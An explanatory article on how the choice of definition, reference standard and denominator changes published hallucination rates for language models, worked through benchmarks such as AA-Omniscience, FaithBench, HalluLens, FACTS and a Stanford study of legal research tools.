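# How the definition of hallucination changes the measured rate

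## What a hallucination rate measures

A hallucination rate is the share of an AI system's outputs that a test counts as made up, unsupported or false. Developers and independent testers publish these rates for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the rates for a single model can differ widely. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had a hallucination rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a rate of 4.2% for the same model on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Both figures can be right, because the two tests use different material and Artificial Analysis calculates its rate only over the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Astra gave a wrong answer to about half of those questions and declined or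 only partly answered the rest.

The announcement lists the benchmark without describing its tasks or scoring, so it is hard to say what that material was. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 12.2% on it, about three times Astra's rate. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The benchmark may therefore concern false claims about what the model can do rather than about the world, but this is a guess from two matching ratios. Artificial Analysis also found an improvement, from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, but its figures give a very different impression of how often the newer model goes wrong.

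### The formula and the six choices

Every hallucination rate has the same general form:

hallucination rate = units flagged as hallucinated ÷ units eligible for the count

The denominator affects the rate as much as the numerator does. Artificial Analysis, in the current version of its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, divides incorrect answers by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted, which leaves out correct answers. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, gets 700 right and 150 wrong, and declines the other 150. Its rate by this formula is 150 out of 300, or 50%. It would be 15% over all the questions, and just under 18% over the questions the model attempted.

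Whoever designs a test has to make six choices before the formula yields a number.

1. The standard, meaning what the test checks an output against. Vectara, a company that runs a long-standing hallucination leaderboard, has models summarize articles and checks each summary against its article. That is a test of faithfulness, or agreement with a supplied text. AA-Omniscience is a test of factuality, or agreement with the facts of the world.
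2. The treatment of refusals. An abstention is a response that declines to answer or says the model does not know. Vectara drops articles that a model did not properly summarize from the denominator, and publishes an "answer rate" beside the hallucination rate because a model could otherwise look good by refusing the difficult ones.
3. The unit. A test can count whole answers or claims, a claim being a single checkable statement extracted from a longer answer. An answer with nine true claims and one false one is one hallucination out of one by the first count and one out of ten by the second.
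4. Omissions. A summary of a drug trial that leaves out the main side effect may contain no false statement at all, and the designer has to decide whether it fails.
5. The judge, which is the model that decides whether an output is hallucinated. It may be a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with instructions. Vectara has used both kinds: according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the company began in 2023 with a detection model called HHEM and later built FaithJudge, a language model that works from a pool of hallucinations annotated by people.
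6. The questions and the conditions, such as how hard the questions are and how long the model may reason before it answers.

A third measurement of Astra shows how much a hallucination rate depends on how it is measured. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, describes running Astra on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It reports both the share of responses with any error and the share that repeat the particular error the user had reported. A model could do well on the second rate while still making new errors. OpenAI warns that neither rate describes ordinary use, because it chose conversations that were prone to hallucination. It also found Astra's advantage over Sol most pronounced when the models had very little time to reason, so the size of the improvement depends on reasoning time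 as well.

### How the word spread

Researchers first used "hallucination" in this sense for systems that turn text or tables of data into new text, though accounts of the term's origin differ. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) dates it to a 2017 paper on generating text from data. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces it to machine translation, where a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues made small changes to input sentences and got translations unrelated to them. In both accounts, a hallucination was output that did not match the input, regardless of whether it was true.

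Summarization research adopted the idea in 2020, when Maynez and colleagues counted as hallucinated any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. If a news report about a flood never names the river and the summary names it correctly, the name counts as a hallucination. This strict definition suits someone who wants to know what the report contained.

By 2023, when Ji and colleagues published a widely used survey, researchers commonly divided hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the agency approved it in 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that nobody can verify from the source,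 such as the name of the river, though it may be true.

Then people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document. There was no longer a source to be unfaithful to, but researchers kept the word and changed its meaning. The survey by Ji and colleagues still defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". In practice, according to Liu and colleagues, that survey and many later papers broadened "source" to include reference databases and general knowledge, until any fluent statement that was wrong could count as a hallucination.

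The older terms stayed in use after this change but took on new meanings. Cossio defines an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the training data or with reality. Under that definition, the correctly named river is not a hallucination, though it is a textbook extrinsic hallucination in the earlier sense. Two papers that report a rate of "extrinsic hallucination" can therefore score that sentence in opposite ways. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes its test from measurements of contradiction with the input or with training data. "Hallucination" can now refer to a mismatch with at least three things: the supplied text, the training data, or the world.

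An even broader definition appears in a proof, reported by Cossio, that hallucination is inevitable. The proof starts from an imaginary function f that assigns one correct output to every possible input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the correct one for at least one input. The proof lists the models and constructs an f that disagrees with each of them on some input, a technique called diagonalization. It concludes that for any computable language model there is some f on which it fails. Even if the proof is sound, it is of little use to a buyer because it doesn't give a rate, which is the share of inputs on which a model fails. One bad input is enough to satisfy the definition, and a stronger version of the theorem yields infinitely many bad inputs but still no share. The definition also counts an abstention as a failure,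 since "I don't know" differs from the correct answer, so a system that declined every question would hallucinate on all of them, whereas under most other definitions it would never hallucinate.

### A proposal to unify the definitions

Liu and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in December 2025, think it is unrealistic to ban or replace the word "hallucination" and that researchers should instead state the assumptions behind every test. They start with the example of a model that is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies general knowledge might call it correct.

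The proposal has three main components. The reference world model, W, is whatever fixes the truth for the task: an article, a database, a web page, the position on a chessboard. Formally it consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (instructions and earlier dialogue, for instance) and rules about which combinations of the two are admissible. The view, V, is the part of that world available to the system when it answers. The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when two disagree. Given an input x, a truth function T then assigns each claim c in the output one of three values, true, false or unknown. The output y hallucinates if at least one of the claims that a user can see in it, a set written C(y), comes out false:

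y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for some c in C(y), given W and P

In an invented example, a museum's chatbot tells a visitor, "The museum closes at six." The museum's printed leaflet gives the closing time as five, and a newer notice on its website gives six. If W contains both documents and P gives precedence to the newer one, the sentence is true. The same sentence is a hallucination if P changes so that print overrides the website, or if P stays the same but W contains only the leaflet.

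The view is not part of the truth function, so an answer can count as a hallucination even when the view is empty. In one of the paper's worked examples, the model has nothing to consult and answers from memory that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. This counts as a hallucination. By the same logic, if the chatbot had received only the leaflet and W contained both documents, "six" would still be true, though it would be a lucky answer and a test of faithfulness to the leaflet would flag it. The view mostly helps to explain an error. Better retrieval may fix the problem if the system never had access to the right document, but if it did have access, something other than retrieval failed.

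The definition fits older usage less neatly than the paper suggests. The paper presents it as covering the earlier definitions, but it counts only false claims and marks claims that nobody can evaluate as unknown. An extrinsic hallucination in the original sense is a claim that nobody can evaluate, so a test can count it only by adding a rule that the source is complete and anything absent from it is false. The paper's summarization example does stipulate a "complete and authoritative" source, so the framework can accommodate the older meaning. But this rule is easy to overlook, and whether the name of the river counts as a hallucination depends on it.

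There is also some tension in how Liu and colleagues treat causes. They want to reserve the word "hallucination" for an incorrect picture of the world, and they set apart the case of a model that is aware of its uncertainty but answers confidently because its training rewarded confident answers. Their formal definition doesn't make this distinction, since it covers only claims in the output, and a wrong guess and a wrong belief can produce the same sentence. Elsewhere they accept that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate through overconfidence. The formal definition is the usable one for measuring a rate, because published tests record what a model wrote and hardly ever record its internal picture.

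Specifying W, V and P still leaves much of the rate undetermined. The definition classifies a single output but does not fix which outputs belong in the denominator, so an abstention could either lower the rate or be excluded from it. The definition also does not count omissions, because C(y) contains only what the output expresses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must still decide how to divide an answer into claims, and that no complete reference exists for open-ended questions about the world. For those questions, they recommend a bounded, dated source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. A test then measures agreement with that source, which does not guarantee truth.

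### The case for separate benchmarks

Norman and colleagues hold that a hallucination benchmark is valid only if experts in the field where people will use the model help to build it from the beginning, and that it should also be open and repeatable. They define a hallucination as a statement that has no qualifying language and that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. This definition would produce a different rate from the unified definition because it excludes false statements that are suitably hedged. It can also count a true statement as a hallucination if its source is missing or inadequate, since the statement is then unverified.

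Their evidence is a small experiment whose results looked sensible on politics but not on medicine. They put 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses to GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, and to a political consultant and a board-certified physician. An automated evaluator scored all the answers on twelve measures. On politics, the total hallucination score was 11.0 for the model and 9.2 for the consultant (lower is better). On medicine, the physician scored much worse than the model, mainly because of the density of factual claims, which the evaluator put at 14.9 for the physician and 5.0 for the model. The physician also cited nothing, and answered "med school" when the researchers asked what sources they would cite if forced to, whereas the model's answers referred to recognizable medical knowledge.

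The consultant helped write the political questions, but the researchers wrote the medical ones from public material and brought in the physician only to answer them. They blame the absurd result on involving the expert too late. That may be part of it, but the scoring seems to be the larger problem. Several of the measures were designed to detect signals such as disclaimers that a text is fictional, and four of them were zero for every answer in both fields. The physician also hedged far more than the model, which should have helped the physician's score under the researchers' own definition. And if "unverified" is read strictly, the physician's uncited answers would fail too, unless the expert judging them waived the need for a citation. With one physician and one model, the experiment is good evidence that a generic score can rank a doctor below a chatbot for answering the way doctors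 do, but much weaker evidence that each field needs its own definition of hallucination.

Liu and colleagues respond to the related objection that summarization, question answering and web-browsing agents each need their own engineering and so gain nothing from a common framework. They answer that the common structure explains why a remedy works in one setting but not in another. Supplying documents helps a great deal when the truth lies in documents, but barely helps when it lies in the state of a running program. The framework can also accommodate most of what Norman and colleagues want, since clinical guidelines can serve as W and a diagnosis that awaits a blood test can be judged "unknown". But it doesn't specify which guidelines to use or when a doctor would regard a question as still open, so the designer of a medical test needs a doctor's help, preferably before the questions are written.

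## Checking against the supplied text or against the world

A statement can be faithful to the supplied text or not, and true of the world or not, which gives four combinations. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, a benchmark for summaries, use the example of a passage in which water has a smell. A model that writes "water is odorless" is right about water, but by their definition it has hallucinated, because the passage contradicts it. Suppose the passage also gives the freezing point of water, correctly, as 0 °C. A summary could then contain any of these statements:

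| Statement in the summary | Matches the passage | True | Faithfulness test | Factuality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water freezes at 0 °C" | Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| "Water has a smell" | Yes | No | Pass | Hallucination |
| "Water is odorless" | No | Yes | Hallucination | Pass |
| "Water freezes at 10 °C" | No | No | Hallucination | Hallucination |

Let a be the share of statements that are unfaithful but true, b the share that are faithful but false, and c the share that are both unfaithful and false. Then:

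faithfulness rate = a + c

factuality rate = b + c

Suppose 12% of a model's statements are true but unsupported by the source, 2% are supported but false, and 5% are both unsupported and false. A vendor could report a hallucination rate of 17% by checking the statements against the source (the faithfulness rate), or 7% by checking them against the world (the factuality rate). The difference between the rates is the first share minus the second. If those two shares were equal, the rates would match even though the two tests flagged partly different statements. When everything in the source is true, no supported statement can be false, so the faithfulness rate is at least as high as the factuality rate, and the gap consists entirely of true statements that the source does not support.

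### True statements that the source does not support

FaithBench gives some idea of how much these statements matter. Bao and colleagues, more than half of them at Vectara, took summaries by ten models from the company's leaderboard. The models came from eight families and were mostly the smallest current version in each, as of 2024. The researchers chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven human annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, then marked every suspect phrase in 660 summaries of 66 passages. At least two annotators worked on each batch. They had three labels for a suspect phrase:

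- Unwanted: a clear hallucination that contradicts the passage, or that adds something the passage does not support or imply and that is not true either.
- Questionable: a case that different people might classify differently.
- Benign: a clear hallucination that a reader would accept or welcome, because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it.

Each summary received the worst label given to any phrase in it. The hallucination rate therefore depends on which labels count as hallucinations, and Bao and colleagues published the rate at three cut-offs. Ranks are in parentheses, with 1 for the lowest rate.

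| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1) | 52.5% (1) | 65.6% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2) | 54.1% (2) | 62.3% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% (3) | 55.7% (3) | 67.2% (4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4) | 62.3% (5) | 83.6% (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% (5) | 59.0% (4) | 65.6% (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% (6) | 70.5% (6) | 80.3% (6) |
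| Phi-3 mini | 63.9% (7) | 73.8% (7) | 78.7% (5) |
| Mistral 7B | 68.9% (8) | 78.7% (9) | 85.2% (9) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% (9) | 75.4% (8) | 83.6% (7) |
| Command-R | 73.8% (10) | 83.6% (10) | 93.4% (10) |

When questionable and benign labels also count as hallucinations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rises from 49% to 84%, and it drops from fourth place to a tie for seventh. GPT-4o's rate rises from 39% to 66%, and it loses first place to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The worst label was questionable in about 13% of each model's summaries, and benign in 21% of Claude's and 13% of GPT-4o's. Claude therefore drops in the ranking largely because it added things that the annotators thought a reader might welcome.

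The ranks are uncertain because each model was tested on few summaries. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that Bao and colleagues calculated the rates over 61 summaries per model rather than 66. One summary would then change a rate by 1.6 percentage points, which is the gap between Llama 3.1 70B in third place and Claude in fourth. But the pattern also appears in the final version of the paper, *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses 75 passages. There Claude goes from 48% and a tie for third to 83% and seventh. None of these rates describes ordinary summaries, since the researchers picked difficult ones, on which most automatic detectors did little better than guessing.

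None of the three cut-offs is a neutral default either. The last column is the closest to a pure faithfulness test. The first also depends on facts about the world, because it counts an unsupported addition as unwanted only if the addition is untrue. Even the sentence about odorless water is hard to classify. It could be "unwanted" because it contradicts the passage, or "benign" because it is true and a reader might welcome the correction.

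The annotators found such cases hard too. Bao and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.748 for summaries that were either consistent or unwanted, 0.679 when benign cases were included, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category. These figures come from a second round, in which the annotators discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. The labels for grey cases therefore depend a good deal on who assigns them, so a gap of a few points in the second or third column is poor evidence that one model is more faithful than another.

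Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, had GPT-4o summarize 31 calls in which a doctor arranged to transfer a patient with a suspected heart attack to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Two resident physicians, from a group of seven, listened to each call and scored the summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including freedom from hallucination. The study defined a hallucination as information that a listener could not verify in the call audio.

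Freedom from hallucination scored 4.4 on average, tied for the lowest of the eight, while accuracy scored 4.6. The raters' comments help to explain the difference. GPT-4o had used vital signs, or a description of the patient as pale or sweating, to infer whether the patient's circulation was stable. In another summary it named hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. The callers had mentioned cirrhosis and an altered mental state but had not made that diagnosis. The raters marked these inferences as hallucinations but did not report them as inaccurate. This does not show that the inferences were true, because the raters worked from the audio, and confirming a diagnosis would take the patient's records.

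The prompt made the conflict worse because it required the number of minutes since the chest pain began, which the callers did not always give. Seven of the 31 summaries contained inferences about timing that nobody had stated. These counted as hallucinations under the definition, even though the prompt in effect required them. The summaries also contained real fabrications. Several times, a summary listed a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready, an error that could change a patient's treatment.

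Wrenn and colleagues suggest scoring fabrications and valid inferences separately. This seems right, since a receiving doctor would want to know which of the two led to a low score. Separate scores would not remove all the disagreement. Across the eight qualities, the paired scores matched exactly 62% of the time, and the average weighted kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.19. Raters would still need a clear rule for what counts as a valid inference.

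### Training data as a third reference

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input or with the training data. When a model answers from memory, the training data is the reference. The paper treats agreement with the world separately, as factuality.

An example about the Olympics illustrates the difference. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Games. "Tokyo" is false, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. "Cape Town" is an extrinsic hallucination, because Cape Town has never hosted the Games and nothing in the training data supports the answer. Now suppose the user supplies a document in which the 2024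 Games took place on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document. "Paris" is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues want separate words because the remedies differ. Declining to answer when uncertain would keep a model from saying "Cape Town", but would not supply the information about Paris. Newer information would correct "Tokyo". The distinction helps a developer work out what to fix.

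Defining hallucination against the training data is less useful to someone who wants to know how often the answers are wrong. A statement is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a false rumor that a model picked up from a website doesn't count. Outsiders also usually can't search a commercial model's training data. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. In one of its tasks, PreciseWikiQA, a language model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages, and a judge compares each answer with one drawn from the page. GPT-4o gave wrong or unverifiable answers to 45% of the questions it attempted. In practice, this task seems little different from a factuality test with Wikipedia as its reference.

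Another task in the benchmark asks about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and counts any description of them as a hallucination. The two standards agree here because neither the training data nor the world supports a description of the store's novels.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also uses this distinction. It combines three HalluLens tasks with RAGTruth, in which people have marked the hallucinated words in answers based on supplied documents. It therefore has separate material for errors against a text and errors in what a model has learned.

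### Separate scores for separate standards

Google's FACTS suite keeps the standards apart by giving each its own test, though it uses the word "factuality" for all of them. "Paris" in the Mars example would be a factuality error in FACTS and a hallucination in HalluLens. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe four parts:

- Grounding checks long answers against a supplied document. The prompt tells the model to use nothing else, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail the whole response.
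- Parametric consists of 2,104 short questions that the model has to answer from memory. Wikipedia contains all the answers.
- Search consists of 1,884 questions that are hard to answer from memory, and gives every model the same web search tool.
- Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images. A response has to cover the essential facts on a list written by people, without contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge.

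Grounding therefore tests faithfulness, Parametric and Search test factuality, and Multimodal tests both. The table gives the December 2025 results for eight of the fifteen models Cheng and colleagues tested. The numbers are percentages of accurate responses, so higher is better.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
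| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 25.7 | 53.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 | 52.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 41.5 | 45.9 |

All of these models now have successors. In March, Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Parametric with 78.9% and Search with 85.6%, slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro.

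The averages for o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus are less than a point apart, but Claude is 26 points ahead on Grounding and o3 is 26 points ahead on Parametric. Claude is therefore the better choice for a company that wants summaries of its own documents, and o3 for one that wants answers from memory. The margins of error on these scores are between two and about three points, so chance does not explain the 26-point gaps. Across all fifteen models, the rank correlation between Grounding and Parametric is only about 0.28, where 1 would mean that both tests rank the models in the same order.

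Subtracting these scores from 100 does not give a hallucination rate. A vague response that avoids the user's request fails Grounding even if the document supports every word, and declining a question lowers a model's Parametric score. The Grounding score also doesn't show whether o3 added true facts from memory or made things up, because both can fail the test.

### Answers that have to pass both checks

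Some products have to meet both standards. A lawyer using a research tool needs a correct account of the law and a citation that supports it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford University, therefore counts an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that does not support the claim. In the paper's example, an answer stating that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, hallucinated if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and incomplete if it has no citation.

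The tools in the study use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Vendors had promoted this method as a cure for hallucination. It can make a model more faithful to the documents, but legal documents are often out of date. In its answer to a trial question excluded from the results, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case, still in good standing, that described the old standard. An answer like this can be faithful to the retrieved text and still be wrong about the law. Computer scientists would often call it grounded, but Magesh and colleagues use the term only for support from law that applies.

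The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before the main tests, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the questions the tools got wrong. Eighty questions covered general legal research, 70 covered particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. A fourth grader who had seen only the written criteria rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time (a kappa of 0.77), much better agreement than for the summaries of heart-attack calls.

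| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate largely because it gave so few complete answers. Among complete answers, it hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and so had more chances to include an error.

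Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The original version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool. A spokesperson told Law360 that research into primary law was not the "intended use" of Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on articles and guides by the company's lawyers. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) includes a related complaint that the researchers had challenged an executive's claim that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" but had not acknowledged that the claim was about the Westlaw tool.

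Both points were fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, and granted access only after the study came out. Magesh and colleagues tested it with their questions in late May, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the product the company had called unsuitable.

The next objection came from Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, who said the study included types of question that the company rarely or never saw. Dahn put the tool's accuracy at about 90% in internal tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this figure with the study's 42%. The comparison exaggerates the conflict somewhat, because the study did not count incomplete answers as accurate. But 90% accuracy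 allows a hallucination rate of at most 10%, well below the study's 33%.

Magesh and colleagues accept that their rate does not estimate how often the tools go wrong in everyday use. They chose difficult questions because those are where lawyers most need research, and because they wanted to test whether retrieval had solved hallucination, as vendors had suggested. Only the vendors know what customers ask. The breakdown by type of question also supports their case. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, which look most like tricks, and hallucination rates remained high on general legal research. The study is good evidence against a claim that hallucinations have disappeared, but much weaker evidence that a law firm would have found errors in a third of Westlaw's answers. Dahn's 90% is harder to assess, because the reply includes neither the questions nor a definition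 of accuracy.

LexisNexis told Lerner, a Law360 reporter, that its own research showed a lower rate than the study did. LexisNexis also used a narrower definition. In its statement, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it promises only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues take this to mean that the links lead to real documents. They point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

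Thomson Reuters executives did not use "hallucination" consistently either. One seemed to use it only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another applied it to any plausible response that was completely false. In a statement carried by infoDOCKET, the company called for researchers and the industry to agree on benchmarks and definitions together. Shared definitions would help, but a vendor that helps write one has an interest in keeping it narrow. The study's definition is closer to what a lawyer needs, because a real case that does not support the argument is of little use in court and takes longer to spot than an invented one.

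### Which standard suits which use

Faithfulness is the right standard when the reader wants to know what a document contains. Magesh and colleagues, who judged legal research against the law, recommend checking contract analysis and document summaries against the input instead. If a contract contains an unusual deadline, its summary should give that deadline, not the customary one. Factuality suits a chatbot that answers from memory. A tool that retrieves documents and answers questions about the world needs both checks, preferably with a separate rate for each, because misread sources and outdated sources need different fixes.

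The choice is hardest when the supplied text is wrong. Bang and colleagues say a developer has to decide whether following the instructions or getting the facts right matters more for the application. Suppose a referral letter gives a patient's dose as 50 milligrams when the doctor meant 5. A faithful summary repeats the dangerous dose. A summary that silently changes it to 5 passes a factuality test but hides the mistake from the people who could trace it. The model may also be wrong about what the doctor meant.

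The safest summary would report that the letter gives 50 milligrams and add that this is far above the usual dose. A strict faithfulness test would flag the warning because it does not come from the letter, though an annotator using FaithBench's labels might call it benign. A hospital that wants such warnings should therefore exempt outside information that the model clearly labels as such. The test should also include some documents with known errors, because accurate documents can't show whether a model repeats a mistake, silently corrects it or points it out.

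## Counting refusals, hedges and wrong guesses

A model that does not know an answer can guess, hedge or decline, and its hallucination rate depends on how a test counts each. *AA-Omniscience* sorts responses into four groups. One of its questions asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

- Correct (c): the model answers 24.8.
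- Partially correct (p): it answers 25, which is accurate but not detailed enough.
- Incorrect (i): it answers 28.0.
- Not attempted (a): it replies that it isn't certain of the value without checking a source.

These counts give at least three different hallucination rates:

rate over all questions = i ÷ (c + p + i + a)

rate over attempted questions = i ÷ (c + p + i)

AA-Omniscience's published rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

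The rate over all questions is the chance that a question will produce a wrong answer. A company that plans to run thousands of questions through a model can use it to estimate how many errors to expect. The rate over attempted questions is the chance that an answer is wrong, which matters more to someone reading one. The published rate is the chance that the model answers wrongly when it fails to give the correct answer. It describes how the model behaves when it lacks the knowledge, and doesn't depend directly on how often that happens.

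The published rate can get worse when a model improves. The model in the earlier example got 700 of 1,000 questions right, got 150 wrong and declined 150. Suppose it learns the answers to 50 of the questions it declined. It still makes 150 errors, so its rate over all questions stays at 15%, and its rate over attempted questions falls from 17.6% to 16.7%. But its published rate rises from 50% to 60%, because the denominator falls from 300 questions to 250.

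Hedged answers are harder to classify. The instructions to AA-Omniscience's judge include a sample question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The reference answer is Carl Ginet. In the sample response, the model says it does not know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The judge has to mark this as not attempted, even though one of the two names is right. Under this rule, a guess that comes with an admission of ignorance is neither rewarded nor penalized. "Probably Alvin Goldman" conveys much the same doubt but would presumably count as incorrect, because it contains no such admission.

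The line between partial and incorrect answers also affects the rate, since a partial answer increases the denominator but not the numerator. Under the same instructions, "28.1 million" is partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million, because it gives more detail than required. A software version given as "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is "1.5.0", although the instructions describe that answer as "correct but incomplete".

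### How the ranking changes

Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test, with revised questions, in October 2026. For each model tested on it, Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy (the percentage of questions answered correctly), the hallucination rate, and a Net Score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect). Any one of these can be calculated from the other two. These numbers don't separate partial answers from abstentions, so the calculations here don't count partial answers as attempts, which makes the rates over attempted questions slightly too high.

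Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, has an accuracy of 68% and a Net Score of 46, so it got 22% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered the other 10%. Its published hallucination rate should be 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%, while its rate over attempted questions is 22 ÷ 90, or about 24%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a Net Score of 54 and a published rate of 11%. If its accuracy is x, it got 0.11 × (1 − x) of the questions wrong, and x − 0.11 × (1 − x) = 0.54. Its accuracy is therefore about 59%. It got just under 5% of all questions wrong, or about 7% of those it attempted.

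The third model, Command A+ from Cohere, has a published rate of 14%, the third lowest on the board. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that Command A+ "knows its limitations", because it had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at the time despite its relatively low accuracy. It scored −4 on the original questions, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. If it scored the same on the new questions, it got about 9% of them right and about 13% wrong.

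| Model | Correct | Published rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Command A+ | about 9% | 14% | about 13% | about 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% |

Command A+ ranks a close second by the published rate but a distant last by the rate over attempted questions. The 59% is an estimate, because the score comes from the older version of the test, but the order doesn't depend on the exact figure. Any negative score means a model got more than half of its answers wrong, partial answers aside, and most models score lower on the new questions than on the old ones. Command A+ gave a definite answer to less than a quarter of the questions, so it seems to avoid guessing on most of those it can't answer, but it is much worse at picking out the ones it can.

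The same arithmetic narrows the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis reports that, on the original questions, Astra scored 43 or 44, depending on how long it reasoned, and Fable scored 43 with an accuracy of 67%. Astra's published rate of 51% implies that it answered about 63% of the questions correctly and 19% incorrectly. Fable's published rate works out at 73%, 22 points higher than Astra's. Over attempted questions, the rates are about 23% for Astra and 26% for Fable.

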